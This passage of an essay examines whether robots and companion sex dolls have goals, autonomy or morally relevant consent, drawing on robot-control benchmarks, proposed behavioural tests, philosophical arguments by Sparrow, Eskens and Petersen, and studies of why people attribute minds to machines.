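The best results come from putting a more general model in control of the robot. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) raised a frozen π0.5's average on LIBERO-PRO from 12.8% to 53.3% by adding a program that directs it and helps it recover from errors. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra direct the arm itself. It succeeded in 786 of 800 LIBERO-PRO trials (98.25%). Its success rate was at least 97% in every group of changed tasks and at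 least 90% in every group with swapped positions.

This comparison somewhat favours GPT-6-Astra, because it had notes from earlier practice on the same families of changed tasks. It was also slow, averaging between 13 and 28 minutes per trial, depending on the group. But it looked at the result of each action before choosing the next, and often noticed a failure and tried something else, so it was clearly not just repeating one movement per scene. The hardest task was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door after the objects had swapped places. GPT-6-Astra managed this in three of ten trials within the normal step limit, and in seven when allowed up to ten times as many steps.

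Cai and colleagues also tested it on a simulated humanoid, where it succeeded in about 96% of trials. A real robot, however, can't keep trying when a failed attempt may break something, and success on real robots depended heavily on the task.

GPT-6-Astra is also a frozen policy, because its weights stay fixed throughout. But it keeps the history of the current trial, so what went wrong two minutes ago can change what it does now. Its policy adapts if "policy" means how the robot acts given what has happened so far in the trial, but not if it means the fixed network. This makes it a better candidate than π0.5 for passing Kenton and colleagues' test on its own.

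None of these experiments repeats what Adams and Dickinson did, though. A robot given a new instruction is told outright what to do differently, but the rats had to work out for themselves that they should press less, based on what pressing led to and what the food was now like.

### A test for a touch-responsive doll

The invented doll with the "arousal" counter can illustrate such a test. When someone touches its hand ten times in quick succession, it plays "Hello" four times and "Don't stop" six times. To test whether it plays "Don't stop" in order to be touched, an experimenter should use a mechanical finger, because a person might unconsciously vary the pressure.

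1. Disconnect the doll from the internet, so that the maker can't update it during the test. Leave it alone for two minutes, which brings the counter to zero. Touch the hand ten times quickly and write down what it plays.
2. Reverse the usual effect of the recordings. Touch the hand every two seconds, but stop for a minute whenever the doll plays "Don't stop". Continue for several hundred touches.
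3. Leave the doll alone for two minutes and repeat the ten quick touches, this time without reacting to anything it plays.
4. Put an identical doll through the same steps, but let a clock decide when the pauses come, so that they have nothing to do with its recordings.

The ten touches at the end serve the same purpose as the test without food. They show what the doll has already learned, without giving it anything new to react to.

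| Hypothesis | Ten touches before | Ten touches after | The doll with clock-timed pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, with or without a counter | 4 "Hello", 6 "Don't stop" | Exactly the same | Exactly the same |
| "Don't stop" serves a goal of being touched | 4 "Hello", 6 "Don't stop" | Fewer "Don't stop" | Little or no change |

The recordings the doll plays during the reversal would be misleading evidence of learning. With uninterrupted touching, 96 of its first 100 recordings would be "Don't stop". In the reversal, every fifth touch brings a "Don't stop", after which the finger pauses for a minute, the counter returns to zero, and the doll starts again with "Hello". Only 20 of 100 recordings would then be "Don't stop". The pauses alone would cause this drop by resetting the counter, but the doll would seem to have learned that these words drive people away. In the final ten touches,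 it would play "Don't stop" 6 times and other recordings 4 times, the same as before.

The test needs a doll that can play at least two recordings for the same touch site. A doll with only one recording per site couldn't change its answer, whatever its goals were. With a chatbot doll, the tester should also check whether touches reach the language model, because otherwise the model can't detect when they stop. If they do, the model may well switch to other words within the same conversation. Repeating the ten touches in a new conversation would show whether any change lasted.

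We don't know whether anyone has run such a test on a doll. The makers' manuals, help pages and interviews don't describe one, and the experiments on robot controllers all used other machines. A maker could have run the test quickly without publishing the result, or read its own code instead. If a doll works only by a fixed table, its behaviour almost certainly wouldn't change when the outcome did.

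### A test for a humanoid

A humanoid can do more, so the test can distinguish between three explanations. This version uses the same logic as the mouse test. A kitchen counter has two identical hatches. The left one leads to the dishwasher and the right one to the rubbish bin.

1. Over several days, tell the robot 100 times to put a cup where it will get washed, and let it see where the cup goes. Continue only if it has learned to use the left hatch.
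2. Swap the chutes underneath. Let the robot watch a spoon go through each hatch, but don't mention cups.
3. Cover the chutes, so that the robot can't see where anything ends up. Give it a cup and the usual instruction 20 times.
4. Do another 20 trials with the instruction to put the cup where it will be thrown away. Run both instructions with the chutes in their original position as well.

| Left hatch leads to | The cup should be | A habit tied to the scene | A fixed link from words to hatch | Goal-directed control |
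|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | Washed | Left | Left | Left |
| Dishwasher | Thrown away | Left | Right | Right |
| Rubbish bin | Washed | Left | Left | Right |
| Rubbish bin | Thrown away | Left | Right | Left |

Most published tests resemble the first two rows, where a robot that has only linked words with movements does as well as one that considers outcomes. Swapping the chutes distinguishes the two robots. A robot that guessed would choose correctly in 18 or more of 20 trials only about once in 5,000 sets of 20, so 20 trials per row are plenty.

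If the robot keeps using the left hatch after the swap, the tester has to rule out that it didn't register the change. The tester can ask it to fetch the spoon that went through the left hatch. If it looks in the dishwasher, it never took in the change, and the trials with the cup don't test its goals. The tester should also run some sessions in which the robot watches a swap that doesn't concern the hatches, such as two drawers changing places. If it changes hatch after that too, it is probably just reacting to novelty.

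A robot that runs only a frozen policy with a few seconds of memory would almost certainly fail, because its input would no longer include any trace of the spoon by the time it held the cup. Its maker could retrain it with the swapped chutes, but any success would then be due to the training. A robot under GPT-6-Astra has a better chance if the demonstration and the trials belong to one session. It could still fail, because Cai and colleagues found that the model can lose track of changes it has made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. If the robot did pass, it would have chosen the hatch by where the hatch led, although the wish to have the cup washed would still be its owner's.

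## Autonomy, and what a programmed refusal shows

The maker of a robot that passed the test with the hatches would probably call it autonomous, and would be right in the engineering sense, which comes from the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 8373. The current edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention".

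The definition requires somebody to intend the task, but it doesn't have to be the machine. A robot lawnmower senses the wire around the lawn, keeps track of its battery and cuts the grass with nobody steering it, so it is autonomous at mowing. If the owner sows wild flowers inside the wire, the mower cuts those too, because it has no way to distinguish a neat lawn from a ruined flower bed.

ISO also ties the degree of autonomy to a particular application, so a robot's legs can be autonomous while its arms are not. A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), includes a "semi-autonomous mode" for such cases, in which a program and a person determine the movements together. Both editions classify a remotely controlled manipulator as a "robotic device", not a robot. If a hidden worker controlled all of a humanoid's movements, it would presumably be a robotic device too.

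The draft sets stricter requirements for a humanoid robot's body than for autonomy. A humanoid robot must travel on its lower limbs and handle things with its upper ones, which excludes RealDoll's new robots because only their heads move. But the draft's example of a robot in "autonomous mode" is a service robot waiting for a command, so a motorised doll that lay still until someone spoke to it could also be in autonomous mode.

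### Five dimensions of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats autonomy as one of five dimensions along which machines and animals can differ as agents. The others are goal-directedness, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can score high on one and low on another, and none of the five requires consciousness.

The lowest level of goal-directedness is having a minimal goal, which Dung attributes to systems as Dennett does. A high score for goal-directedness requires goal-directed control.

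For Dung, autonomy begins with starting one's own behaviour. A cat hunts unprompted, whereas ChatGPT does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt. The ISO draft counts waiting for a command as autonomous, but Dung would give a machine no credit for it. For a high score, a system must also learn enough to develop goals that its designer never intended.

Efficacy is the power to change the world without help. A program that only gives a person information to act on has none. One that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has a little, and one that acts on physical things without help or monitoring has a lot. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on everything else, so a low efficacy score is weak evidence about a mind.

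Following Butlin, Dung holds that planning requires at least a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and he gives higher scores for longer plans. A satellite navigation unit scores zero for planning because it learns nothing, which suggests that Dung's dimension mixes planning with flexibility.

Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system qualifies if it has beliefs that it can combine in new ways and correct using evidence, and if it can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Less demanding conditions may also be enough.

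A system without at least a minimal goal scores zero on all five of Dung's dimensions of agency. A robot that moved entirely at random might start up on its own and knock over a lamp, but Dung doesn't count it as an agent because its independence would serve no goal.

Dung doesn't score dolls or humanoids. The scores below apply the five criteria to the invented doll with the "arousal" counter, to a typical doll with a chatbot, and to a humanoid that learned to balance from reward and works without a remote operator.

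| Dimension | Touch-responsive doll | Doll with a chatbot | Humanoid with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None: its recordings don't serve to reach or keep any state | Minimal: the model keeps producing fitting replies to very different remarks | Minimal: it stays upright when pushed and often finishes a task from a new starting point |
| Autonomy | None: it waits for a touch, and a programmer fixed every answer | None if it only answers; minimal if it also starts conversations | Minimal: it balances without prompting, but a frozen policy develops no new goals |
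| Efficacy | None: it has no goal for its sounds to serve | None or very little: its words change things only through the owner | Low while people supervise it, high if it moves real objects with nobody watching |
| Planning | None: it has learned nothing | Minimal if its model learned from reward over several steps, otherwise none | Minimal: reward taught it to take a step now to prevent a fall later |
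| Intentionality | None: it has no beliefs | Not shown: it can discuss its reasons, but they may not be what produces its replies | Not shown: it may keep track of where things are, but that isn't reflection on reasons |

If the maker put a heater with a thermostat in the touch-responsive doll, the doll would have a minimal goal and would count as an agent on Dung's account. "Don't stop" would still be a recording, because the doll would be an agent only with respect to its own temperature.

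The chatbot's score for goal-directedness should be interpreted with similar care. Dung credits basic language models with the goal of predicting text accurately, but that goal does not support the doll's claim that it missed its owner.

Intentionality is the hardest to score. Dung suggests judging it from a system's verbal reasoning and from methods that track what it represents internally. A doll with a good language model produces plenty of verbal reasoning, and may argue well about its own motives. Tracking its internal representations requires access to the model's internals, which an owner who rents the model over the internet doesn't have.

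Dung's account ranks one system above another only if the first is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. The humanoid and the doll with a chatbot therefore both rank above the touch-responsive doll. The humanoid doesn't clearly rank above the doll with a chatbot, because the chatbot's large language model may plan much further ahead than the humanoid's towel-folding controller.

### What triggers the "no"

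A machine can refuse its user without having a will, even though refusal looks like the best evidence of one because the machine stops doing what the user wants. A cash machine, for example, refuses an overdrawn customer to protect the bank's money, and it loses nothing itself if a fault makes it pay out anyway. A doll's refusal raises three questions: what triggers it, what it protects, and whether anything in the doll is worse off when the user ignores it.

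TrueCompanion advertised Roxxxy's "Frigid Farrah" character as reluctant about sexual touch. A touch signal combined with a setting the user had chosen would trigger this reluctance, so it results from the user's earlier choice. It protects nobody, and if the user continues, the robot plays the next recording.

Samantha's designer gave it a mode in which it stops responding. Touch could change its mode, so the trigger is probably too much touch or the wrong kind. The invented doll could do the same with one more rule, which would make it ignore every touch from when the counter reaches 10 until it returns to zero. Because the counter falls by one point every ten seconds, the doll would stay silent for 100 seconds. A user might feel shut out by an offended partner, but the doll's body would be as accessible as before. The counter would fall at the same speed whether the user apologised, left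 the room or carried on touching the doll.

RealDoll's planned robots would refuse sex at the start. According to the summary of Fullerton's article, they "won't have sex until you've learned about consent". Such a robot has motors only in its head, so it can't physically prevent anything. Presumably the program records whether the user has finished the lesson and withholds some conversation until then. The robot is no worse off if the user skips the lessons. If they work, they protect people the user meets later, and they may also protect the company, which faces growing scrutiny of chatbot ethics.

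A doll that runs on a general language model may also refuse because the model's developer trained it to decline certain requests. The owner of a Realbotix robot can connect a different model, which may not refuse the same requests.

Makers have a commercial reason to keep refusals rare. According to Ms. Magazine's *‘The Bride!’ Speaks Back*, RealDoll's talking dolls are programmed not to say anything mean. *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless*, in the Dutch university newspaper Mare, warns that AI sex robots go along with their users' fantasies, including violent ones. Both descriptions are general, and neither article reports a test of a particular doll, but they fit the commercial incentive.

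Hardly anyone would call the refusals that do protect part of a machine a "no". Realbotix's motors shut down after a hard collision; otherwise the gears might break. In the ISO draft's semi-autonomous mode, a program can override the person at the controls to avoid a collision. Unlike a doll's spoken "no", these responses follow from what would happen to the machine. Whether broken gears would be bad for the robot or only for its owner is the old dispute about self-maintenance.

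### What a refusal represents

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, agrees that present robots have nothing at stake. A robot that isn't sentient is never "someone", so sex with it is strictly speaking masturbation, and whether it would have consented doesn't matter for the robot's sake. He thinks its refusal still matters because of what it depicts.

Sparrow imagines a robot that looks like a woman and sometimes says no. If the user persists, it backs away, and if he still persists, it struggles and shouts that he is raping it. This is much more than any doll on sale can do. A script with three steps would produce the same sequence, even though the robot appears to be trying one means after another to reach a goal. Better evidence of a goal would be a robot that dropped the steps that had failed with this user, kept the ones that had worked, and avoided him the next day.

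Sparrow's argument applies to either kind of robot. A user who continues is representing the rape of a woman, much as a scene in a play can represent one although the actor isn't refusing anything. He concludes that building robots to serve such fantasies would be wrong because it may lead to more rapes of real women, expresses disrespect for women, and shows a serious defect of character.

Evidence could settle only the prediction about real rapes, and Sparrow expects that prediction to leave many critics unconvinced, as similar claims about pornography and violent video games have. He accepts that without it, the case against enjoying such representations has to rest on virtue ethics, which judges people by what they take pleasure in as well as by the consequences of their actions. That case will probably not persuade readers who think a private fantasy is nobody else's business.

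Leaving out the refusal doesn't solve the problem either. If sex with a robot that says nothing represents sex without consent, the silent robot is open to the same objections as the one that says no. If it represents consensual sex, particularly because the maker designed the robot to consent every time, it suggests that women are always available. Sparrow acknowledges that the first option has odd results, since nobody says that the user of a sex toy rapes it, and a doll differs from the toy only in shape. He rejects the suggestion that silence should count as refusal only in robots that can say yes, because it confuses the importance of real consent with what an act depicts.

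Sparrow's argument applies to RealDoll's consent lessons. He thinks even well-meant refusals are a problem, because some users will experiment with overriding them. If the robot says it won't have sex yet but can't stop the user from going ahead, the lesson gives such users a refusal to override.

### Why a robot's consent is not needed

*Is Sex With Robots Rape?* (Eskens, 2017) starts from a puzzle about consent. Sex with an unconscious person is wrong because that person can't give valid consent. A robot can't give valid consent either, yet most people don't think this makes sex with a robot wrong.

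Consent is valid only if the one who gives it knows the relevant facts, acts voluntarily, and can weigh what the act involves. The doll doesn't meet these conditions, so its maker can't make it consent by programming it to say "yes". Its programmed "yes" and "no" both lack moral force.

Eskens rejects three explanations of the difference between robots and people:

- Robots are artificial. But then a person's consent would matter less with every artificial body part.
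- Robots can't be harmed. But sex with an unconscious person is wrong even if it leaves no trace and the victim never finds out.
- Robots are much further from being able to consent. But consent is either valid or not, and falling far short of the threshold is no different in this respect from just missing it.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Established accounts base this status on sentience, and some philosophers add capacities such as self-awareness and thinking about the future. People and animals have moral status even when they can't consent, so others must not have sex with them. Eskens argues that the sex robots of the near future will have no moral status and that nobody will therefore need their consent. Sex with them could still be wrong for other reasons, including Sparrow's.

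This is a good explanation as long as the robots are not sentient, which Eskens assumes. Philosophers who think some kind of agency might be enough for moral status without feeling could also challenge it. Dung doesn't endorse their view but works out what kind of agency it would require. A minimal goal wouldn't be enough, because a system can have one without its interests mattering to it in any moral sense. Long-term plans might make destroying a system worse, since they give it more to lose, but only if its interests already matter. The most likely basis for moral status is intentionality, because a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them may come to care about them as a result.

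The touch-responsive doll has no moral status on either view. The status of the doll with a chatbot is a little less certain on the agency view, because its intentionality is scored "not shown" rather than "none". Its spoken "no" doesn't raise that score, since a program that only imitates human conversation would refuse in the same words.

### Could a designed desire be the robot's own?

Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, agrees that nobody can wrong today's sex robots any more than a toaster. His subject is a possible future robot that really feels pleasure and really has goals of its own. He argues that designing such a robot to want sex with people need not wrong it:

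1. What a creature enjoys depends on how it is made. Cats don't care for doughnuts, and people see nothing special in catnip. A designer could largely choose what a sentient robot enjoys.
2. The designer could choose its desires too. The robot wouldn't start with human desires and then lose them, because it would want these things from the beginning.
3. A robot with fundamentally different desires would have been a different robot. So the designer hasn't taken a better life away from this one.
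4. If nobody owns the robot and it may live as it likes, it is about as free as a person, whom evolution has also equipped with a desire for sex.

Petersen thinks that if autonomy matters, it would be wrong to let anyone own a robot with the mind of a person. This would rule out selling such a robot the way dolls are usually sold.

Mark Walker had already objected to this kind of design, using the example of a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, whose makers give it the desire to look after two particular children. In his view, this makes the robot a slave to that desire and denies it the chance to choose its own plan of life. Petersen replies that people don't choose their need for food either. They count as autonomous because they can reflect on their desires and sometimes resist them, an idea he connects with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Gandhi, for example, could talk himself out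 of eating. In Petersen's view, if a robot could resist its desires in the same way and decided against sex, forcing it would be wrong.

Walker also doubted that the robot's preference for existing settles anything. Someone who has to choose between one punch and two will choose one, but would rather have none. Petersen thinks the comparison is unfair because a life worth living is more like a kiss than a punch. It would be foolish to refuse one kiss because two had been possible. If it were permissible to create only the best possible lives, hardly anyone could have children.

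In *Confronting Emerging New Technology*, a review of the book that contains Petersen's essay, McClelland (2017) attacks the premise. He calls Petersen's prediction of sentient sex robots one of the book's "more scandalous" passages, and notes that Petersen claims a wide consensus among philosophers but cites only two others. The robots in the book would need human-level artificial intelligence. McClelland cites a poll in which 41% of experts expected this to take more than 50 years and another 41% said "never". He also expected the first real sex robots to cost more than $3 million each. He thinks the book's contributors fell into an "imagination trap" by relying on film robots, which had human actors inside them, instead of engineering evidence.

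Some of this is out of date. General-purpose models now hold open conversations and direct robot arms through unfamiliar tasks, and RealDoll expects to charge less than $25,000, though for a doll that moves only its head. But greater ability doesn't show that a machine feels or wants anything. Petersen says explicitly that he accepts the possibility on authority, so McClelland's complaint that it lacks support still applies. That complaint doesn't affect the conditional claim, because whether a designed desire could be a robot's own doesn't depend on when somebody builds such a robot.

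The origin of a desire can't be the whole test of autonomy for the robot, just as it couldn't be for Dretske's bird. Reflection is a better test, but a designer could rig it. Suppose engineers give a robot a desire for sex and choose the standards by which it judges its desires so that this one always passes. The robot's approval would show only that the engineers had designed it to approve. Petersen could answer that parents and cultures shape people's standards too. They do, but much less exactly, and children grow up to hear from people who disagree. The robot's endorsement is better evidence of autonomy if a good argument could have led it to the opposite conclusion, and it would then have acted on that conclusion.

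A desire can probably be designed and still be one's own, but not if somebody else can reset it whenever they like. If a robot with the mind of a person had trait settings like Harmony's, raising its affection from 3 to 10 would replace the desires it already had. Petersen allows the designer to choose the desires at the start, but he regards replacing them later as brainwashing and as wrong.

If its owner argues that it should stop flirting, the doll with a chatbot may agree, give reasons and stop. This may seem to pass the test of reflection, but the change may last only as long as the conversation, or until the owner deletes a saved line of text. It is also unclear whether the doll ever had a desire to flirt, or only a style of reply.

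Eskens's conditions for valid consent would begin to apply to the robot that Petersen imagines, but the robot would have difficulty meeting the requirement that consent be voluntary. Undue influence from someone else makes consent invalid, and building in the desire gives a designer more influence than any amount of pressure could. Petersen's best answer is that pressure overrides what someone already wants, and before the robot was designed there was nobody to pressure. That answer is more convincing for a general liking for sex than for a desire aimed at a paying customer. Petersen finds it "at least a bit shady" to build a robot that could only ever be happy with one particular person.

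Sparrow sets sentient robots aside for most of his paper, but he notes that doing anything to one without its consent would violate its right to autonomy. He is less sure that rape would harm a robot as it harms people. A robot that didn't care about sex might find it no worse than theft, while one designed as a sexual partner might care a great deal and suffer for it. The design that would make Petersen's robot eager could therefore also make a violation worse. Petersen admits that his conclusion persuades him only intellectually. If enough reasonable people still reject it after calm discussion, he would rather not build the robots, because failing to create some happy robots would be a much smaller mistake than creating a new race of slaves.

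## Why people see goals in these machines

Nobody has built a robot like the one Petersen imagines, yet people already say that a doll likes them or that a robot is trying to help. They may be right about some machines. But people also see wishes and plans in objects that certainly have none, so a machine's actually having goals can't be the only reason people believe it does.

### Two triangles and a disc

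In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others saw living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

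Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people. The group's answers show how closely viewers agree, but not that viewers see shapes as people without being told to. Thirty-five (97%) called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 (92%) thought the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel attributed this agreement mainly to timing and contact. The disc seems to be hiding because it moves inside while the triangles are colliding.

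A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner escaping execution, and in another it was a father whose wife and child left him. Reversing the order of the movements was enough to make viewers see quite different motives in the same pieces of cardboard.

If 33 out of 34 people see living beings at work where there are none, one more person's impression of a goal is very weak evidence. Even if people never missed a real goal, the impression would multiply the odds that a goal is present by only

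$$\frac{P(\text{impression} \mid \text{goal})}{P(\text{impression} \mid \text{no goal})} = \frac{1}{33/34} \approx 1.03.$$

Heider and Simmel's film is an extreme case because they arranged the movements to look like a fight and a chase. A doll lying still would fool fewer people. Viewers correctly recognized what the filmmakers meant to show, but attributed it to the cardboard shapes. A user can make the same mistake when a doll says "Don't stop", a line its maker wrote.

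The philosopher Jon Bowen views such impressions more favourably in *AI & Agency* (Newman, Birhane and colleagues, 2019). He argues that goal-directed behaviour is a real pattern with visible signs, and that perception evolved to detect it because animals benefit from knowing what others are after. For example, a dropped object stops at the ground, but a person who wants to go further down can fetch a shovel. Even infants seem to distinguish animate from inanimate motion when they see only moving points of light.

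Bowen is probably right that people are good at recognizing goals in animals. But a figure in a film can show the signs of a goal without any flexibility in its behavior. The large triangle appears to try the door and then break through the walls, but its path would be the same whatever the viewer did. The same is true of a doll that plays back a recorded movement.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

In 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed the press two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He wanted to find out how much lifelike behaviour a few richly connected parts could produce. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes) and two motors, one for driving and one for steering.

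| What the tortoise meets | What the circuit does | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Keeps turning the front wheel and drives at half speed | Exploring |
| A moderate light | Stops the steering motor and drives at full speed | Making for the light |
| A very bright light | Steers again at half speed while driving at full speed | Shying away |
| An obstacle or a slope | Alternates between the settings for darkness and for a very bright light | Struggling to get free |

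Light on the tortoise's photocell shortens the cycle between its two settings. The tortoise therefore deals with an obstacle more quickly when an attractive light is nearby, which looks like impatience.

Walter understood all this perfectly well. Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) prints his notes, in which he explains that a tortoise sometimes seems to arrange light objects neatly against the wall merely because it keeps pushing them aside. Yet he also used words like "discernment" and "self-recognition". The second of these came from the headlamp, which lit up only while the steering motor was running:

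1. The photocell detects the lamp's reflection in a mirror.
2. The steering motor stops, which turns off the lamp.
3. The reflection disappears, so the steering motor starts and the lamp comes back on.

The tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the mirror. Walter thought that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in concluding that it recognized itself. But any lamp that went out whenever the photocell detected it should produce the same behavior, so the circuit doesn't need to represent the tortoise itself.

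Holland also doubts that the surviving photograph shows the dance. Walter had put a candle on the tortoise's back to record its path, and the candle was much brighter than the headlamp and stayed lit. The trace looks more like the path of a robot repeatedly approaching the reflected light and bumping into the mirror. A BBC newsreel is even less reliable evidence of purpose. In its last sequence, Elsie heads straight for the hutch, almost certainly because someone had disabled the steering.

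People who watched the tortoises were partly right to see goals in them. A tortoise could reach a lamp from many starting points and work its way round obstacles, so it had a minimal goal, which "it looks for light" describes fairly. But observers also attributed hunger, playfulness and a sense of self to the tortoises, which went beyond anything in the circuit.

### Fear and love with two wires

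In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg made the same point with imaginary machines even simpler than the tortoises. One has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to one motor.

Suppose that there is a lamp ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right one 4. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side at a speed equal to its reading, the left wheel turns at 6 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 4. With the wheels a distance $w$ of 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle's rate of turning is

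$$\omega = \frac{v_R - v_L}{w} = \frac{4 - 6}{10} = -0.2 \text{ radians per second},$$

which is about 11 degrees per second to the right, away from the lamp. As the light on the sensors gets weaker, the vehicle slows down. It seems to have fled from the lamp and calmed down at a safe distance.

Crossing the wires swaps the two speeds. The vehicle now turns left, speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits the lamp. The wires can instead slow the motors, for example by setting each wheel's speed to 10 minus the reading.

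| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Result | Braitenberg's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, light speeds up the wheel | 6 | 4 | Turns away and slows down | Fear |
| Crossed, light speeds up the wheel | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the lamp and speeds up | Aggression |
| Same side, light slows the wheel | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it | Love |
| Crossed, light slows the wheel | 6 | 4 | Turns away and speeds up | Exploration |

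Braitenberg chose these names to show how easily psychological language comes to mind even when we know the wiring. He proposed a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's page about a simulator for the vehicles, explains this to mean that guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that behaves that way.

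The "loving" vehicle has a minimal goal, since it turns towards the lamp from various positions and comes to rest facing it. If someone moves the lamp a little, an observer who thinks "it loves the lamp" will correctly predict that the vehicle will follow. But if someone switches the lamp off, the same observer will wrongly expect the vehicle to wait or search. Instead, both sensors read 0, both wheels turn at 10, and the vehicle drives straight ahead at top speed.

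### What people say about a humanoid in photographs

Triangles and wheeled vehicles don't look like people, so they show the effect of movement alone. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) studied the humanoid research robot iCub. They gave 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories, each told in three photographs, in which iCub grasps, points or looks at things. A slider under each story ran from 0, for a fully mechanical explanation such as a calibration of the motors, to 100, for a fully mental one such as curiosity.

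The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 27 (30.3%) had an average above 50. The slider started at 50, so the fact that the average was well above zero, which Marchesi and colleagues stress, shows only that people didn't always push it all the way to the mechanical end. The range between stories is more informative. Averages ran from 10.07 for the most mechanical story to 78.16 for the most mental, although every picture showed the same robot. The researchers had digitally edited the pictures for some of the stories.

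The people in some pictures may have made the robot's behaviour seem more deliberate. The researchers' statistical analysis didn't identify the number of people as a factor, but in the listed scores, the 13 stories that include people average 50.4 and the other 21 average 34.8. Eight of the nine stories that score above 50 show one person with the robot. The explanations also differed from story to story, so this doesn't prove that the people raised the scores. If a person's presence does have this effect, it will affect doll owners whenever they watch the doll, because they are there too.

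Participants who chose "it is curious" as the more plausible explanation didn't necessarily believe that iCub was literally curious. The questionnaire also had no human comparison, because participants found mechanical explanations of a person's behaviour too strange. Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared explanations of human and robot behaviour, using stories such as one in which a person or a robot burns a cake. People explained both in much the same mental terms, but they were less confident about the robot.

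Marchesi and colleagues also describe three conditions that make people more likely to treat something as human: its features remind them of human beings, they need company or want to interact smoothly, and their character or circumstances, such as loneliness, encourage it. A companion doll sold to a lonely person meets all three even before it is switched on. People also differ in how readily they do this with robots. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a revised test for measuring these differences.

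### Looks, gaze and speech

More recent research suggests that people's first impressions of robots differ from their considered opinions. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that a robot's appearance changed the explanations people expected from it. Yet people seemed to attribute mental capacities even to the least human-looking robot. In an earlier study that asked about mental capacities directly, people attributed them to a robot only once it looked sufficiently human. The results may differ because people automatically credit robots with minds but hesitate to say so when asked. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* describes a similar conflict, in which people may intuitively respond to robots as if they had minds while believing that robots are programmed machines.

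*The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* found that eye contact affected how much onlookers thought an agent was trying to communicate, about equally for human-looking agents and robots. The robots had eyes that resemble human ones. Studies that did find a difference had used robots such as NAO, whose eyes don't move. Doll makers also use human-like eyes, so a motor that turns them towards the user can make the doll seem to want to say something, even if its program has no speech ready.

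People can also use a robot's gaze without deciding what the robot wants. In one experiment in *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, participants faced iCub with two bottles in front of them. A sound indicated whether the task required something to drink or something for the laundry, and the robot then looked at the right bottle or the wrong one. The researchers caution that a match between gaze and task doesn't imply that the robot and the person share an intention.

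Beliefs about who controls a robot also matter. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* cites evidence that people give more weight to gaze when they think it reveals the intentions of a sentient being. They would be right to do so with a teleoperated humanoid, although the intentions would be the operator's.

Speech doesn't always lead people to see full intent in a machine. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) concludes from brain responses that people only partly treat an AI's ironic remarks as intentional. None of these experiments varied how a robot responds to touch, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the dolls' most distinctive feature.

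People's beliefs about robots can also change when the robots themselves don't. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment in which two groups watched different videos. Belief that robots could have a conscious mind averaged 6.36 in one group and 3.02 in the other. The group with the stronger belief also expected to feel more comfortable around robots and was more interested in having one as a companion. Consciousness isn't the same as having goals, but the result gives companies a commercial reason to suggest that their robots have minds.

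### Promises of love and loyalty

UBTech's advertising for its U1 companion robots openly encourages people to see goals in them. In AFP's *AI love you?*, Michael Tam, who runs the company's consumer brand, promises "an endless love" from a robot that will always be loyal and never betray its owner. UBTech (2026) calls the robots "emotionally responsive companions" in its launch announcement and reports 13,361 orders by launch day. It also plans to donate 100 robots with the faces and voices of particular people to recipients such as children living apart from a parent and old people living alone. A familiar face would remind recipients of that person's wishes, even though the program may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

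The promise of loyalty is probably true in a trivial sense. We call a friend loyal for staying when leaving would have been easier, but a U1, like any other appliance, has nowhere else to go. "Unconditional" love is a stranger thing to advertise as a sign of feeling. A parent who loves a child unconditionally acts very differently when the child is ill, frightened or in trouble. A machine whose affection stays the same whatever happens to its owner responds like the doll that plays "Don't stop" at every touch.

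Some customers may understand this and want the robot anyway. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) quotes a social media user who would gladly buy a U1 if it could support her emotionally, remind her to take her medication and call for help when she fell ill. She thinks a companion that can never betray or abandon her is worth the price. She may expect devotion, or she may only like the idea of a companion that can't leave.

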